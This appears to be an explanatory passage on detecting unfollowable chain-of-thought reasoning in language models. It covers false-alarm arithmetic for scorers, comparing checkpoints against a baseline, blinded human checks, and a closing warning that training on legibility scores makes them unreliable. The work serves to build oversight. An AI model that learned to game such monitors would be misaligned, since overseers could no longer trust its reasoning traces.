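A grammar scorer would have been right to flag the Targon traces, since nobody could follow them, but blaming R1's training would have been a mistake. Before blaming training, a developer can run the same prompts on another server and compare the accuracy of the answers. The developer can also check whether the final answers are garbled, because nostalgebraist had seen bad servers garble those too, whereas Mythos 5's writing usually became readable again before the model addressed a person.

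In the repeat, the judge, GPT-4o, also mixed up different problems. Its worst rating for a Novita trace was 5, which it gave to only three examples. All three explanations mentioned "some syntactical errors", and one added that the chemical notation might confuse readers who didn't know it. *What counts as illegible reasoning?*, a post by another researcher, likewise describes trouble reproducing illegible reasoning in open models and limits to what model judges can detect.

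### Why most flags will be wrong

Suppose that 200 of a model's 10,000 traces are unfollowable, and that a scorer catches 60% of them, or 120. If it also wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,800, that adds 980 false alarms. Only 120 of the 1,100 flags are right, or about 11%. In general, if $b$ is the share of traces that are unfollowable, $r$ the share of those that the scorer catches and $f$ its false-alarm rate on the rest, the share of flags that are right is

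$$\frac{r\,b}{r\,b + f\,(1-b)}.$$

The invented test results above can produce exactly these totals. They do so if the 10,000 traces contain the four kinds in these numbers:

| Kind of trace | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear prose | 8,820 | 5% | 441 |
| Followable shorthand | 980 | 55% | 539 |
| Fluent nonsense | 80 | 15% | 12 |
| Garbled text | 120 | 90% | 108 |

The scorer's flags were correct 64% of the time on the test set but are correct 11% of the time in normal use, even though its four error rates haven't changed.

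Shorthand causes nearly half of the flags. If the developer could reduce the false-alarm rate for shorthand to 5%, the same as for clear prose, about 20% of flags would be correct. Catching all 200 unfollowable traces, with the false alarms unchanged, would raise the figure only to 17%. For this mix of traces, teaching the scorer to tolerate shorthand would help the reviewer more than catching every unfollowable trace. But it wouldn't catch any of the 80 unfollowable traces that the scorer now misses.

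A scorer can save reviewers time even when about nine in ten of its flags are wrong. A reviewer would have to read about 6,000 randomly picked traces to find 120 that people can't follow, but only 1,100 traces flagged by the scorer. The developer still can't report the flagged share, 11%, as the share of traces that people can't follow, because the true share is 2%.

The same scorer's flags are right much more often where unfollowable text is common. If a fifth of the traces on some task were unfollowable, as might happen in long attempts at a puzzle like the one Mythos 5 struggled with, 60% of the flags would be right.

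### Comparing a model with its earlier self

An alarm needs a cutoff, but Golovneva and colleagues found none that worked on every dataset. A developer can instead compare the model with an earlier checkpoint, a copy saved during training, on a fixed set of prompts. If readers have checked the earlier checkpoint's traces and can follow nearly all of them, its scores provide a baseline for each subject.

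Everything apart from the model should stay the same:

- the prompts, and the mix of subjects and languages;
- the provider and its settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is;
- the scorer, the way of splitting the trace, and the treatment of formulas.

In the exchange that led to the repeated R1 test, the original author recalled that a low temperature made illegible traces less common.

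For each subject, the developer can set the cutoff so that it flags, say, 1% of the earlier checkpoint's traces. With 500 prompts and four traces for each, that is 20 flags. If the new checkpoint is no different, it would usually get between about 11 and 29 flags by chance, so a count of 40 would be worth investigating. The real range is probably wider, because traces for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Rerunning the old checkpoint with different random seeds would show how wide it is.

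*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) compares checkpoints of a model after 100 and 200 steps of training that compresses its reasoning. It also tests each checkpoint after further training meant to make it easier to monitor. GPT-5.6-Luna rates four traces per question using the Google DeepMind prompts. The paper combines legibility $L$ and coverage $C$ as $\sqrt{LC}$, so a trace with 4 for legibility and 1 for coverage gets 2. It reports both the mean over all traces and the mean of the worst trace for each question.

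Reporting the worst trace for each question makes rare failures easier to see. If 2% of traces are garbled and the failures are independent, nearly 8% of questions will have at least one garbled trace among four. The number of traces per question has to stay the same at every checkpoint, since the worst of eight tends to look worse than the worst of four.

Comparing every checkpoint with one fixed early checkpoint is safer than comparing each only with the one before, because ten small changes in the same direction might each look like chance even when their total is obvious.

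Even in a careful comparison, a change of style can look like a loss of followability. The scorer in the earlier example flagged 1,100 of 10,000 traces. If the number of unfollowable traces doubles to 400 and the false-alarm rate stays at 10%, the scorer flags only 100 more. If instead the share of followable traces written in shorthand doubles from 10% to 20%, it flags 490 more, even though nothing has become harder to follow.

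For this reason, when the alarm goes off, a reader should check some traces before anyone decides that the model has become harder to follow. The reader should get a random selection of flagged traces from both checkpoints, without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, and try to state each trace's next result, as in the validation test. If the reader does equally well on both sets, the model has probably only changed its style. If the reader does worse on the new traces, the developer can rule out a faulty server and then look for the stage of training where the change began.

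The reader should also get some unflagged traces, because fluent nonsense rarely sets off the alarm. In the example, 80 of the 8,900 unflagged traces are unfollowable, so a random sample of 300 would contain two or three. That is too few to estimate the miss rate well, but finding ten would be a clear sign that the scorer is missing more than the validation test suggested.

The Google DeepMind team advises against training on its legibility and coverage ratings, because a measure tends to stop being reliable when it becomes a target. The same applies to a grammar score if developers reward the model for scoring well on it.
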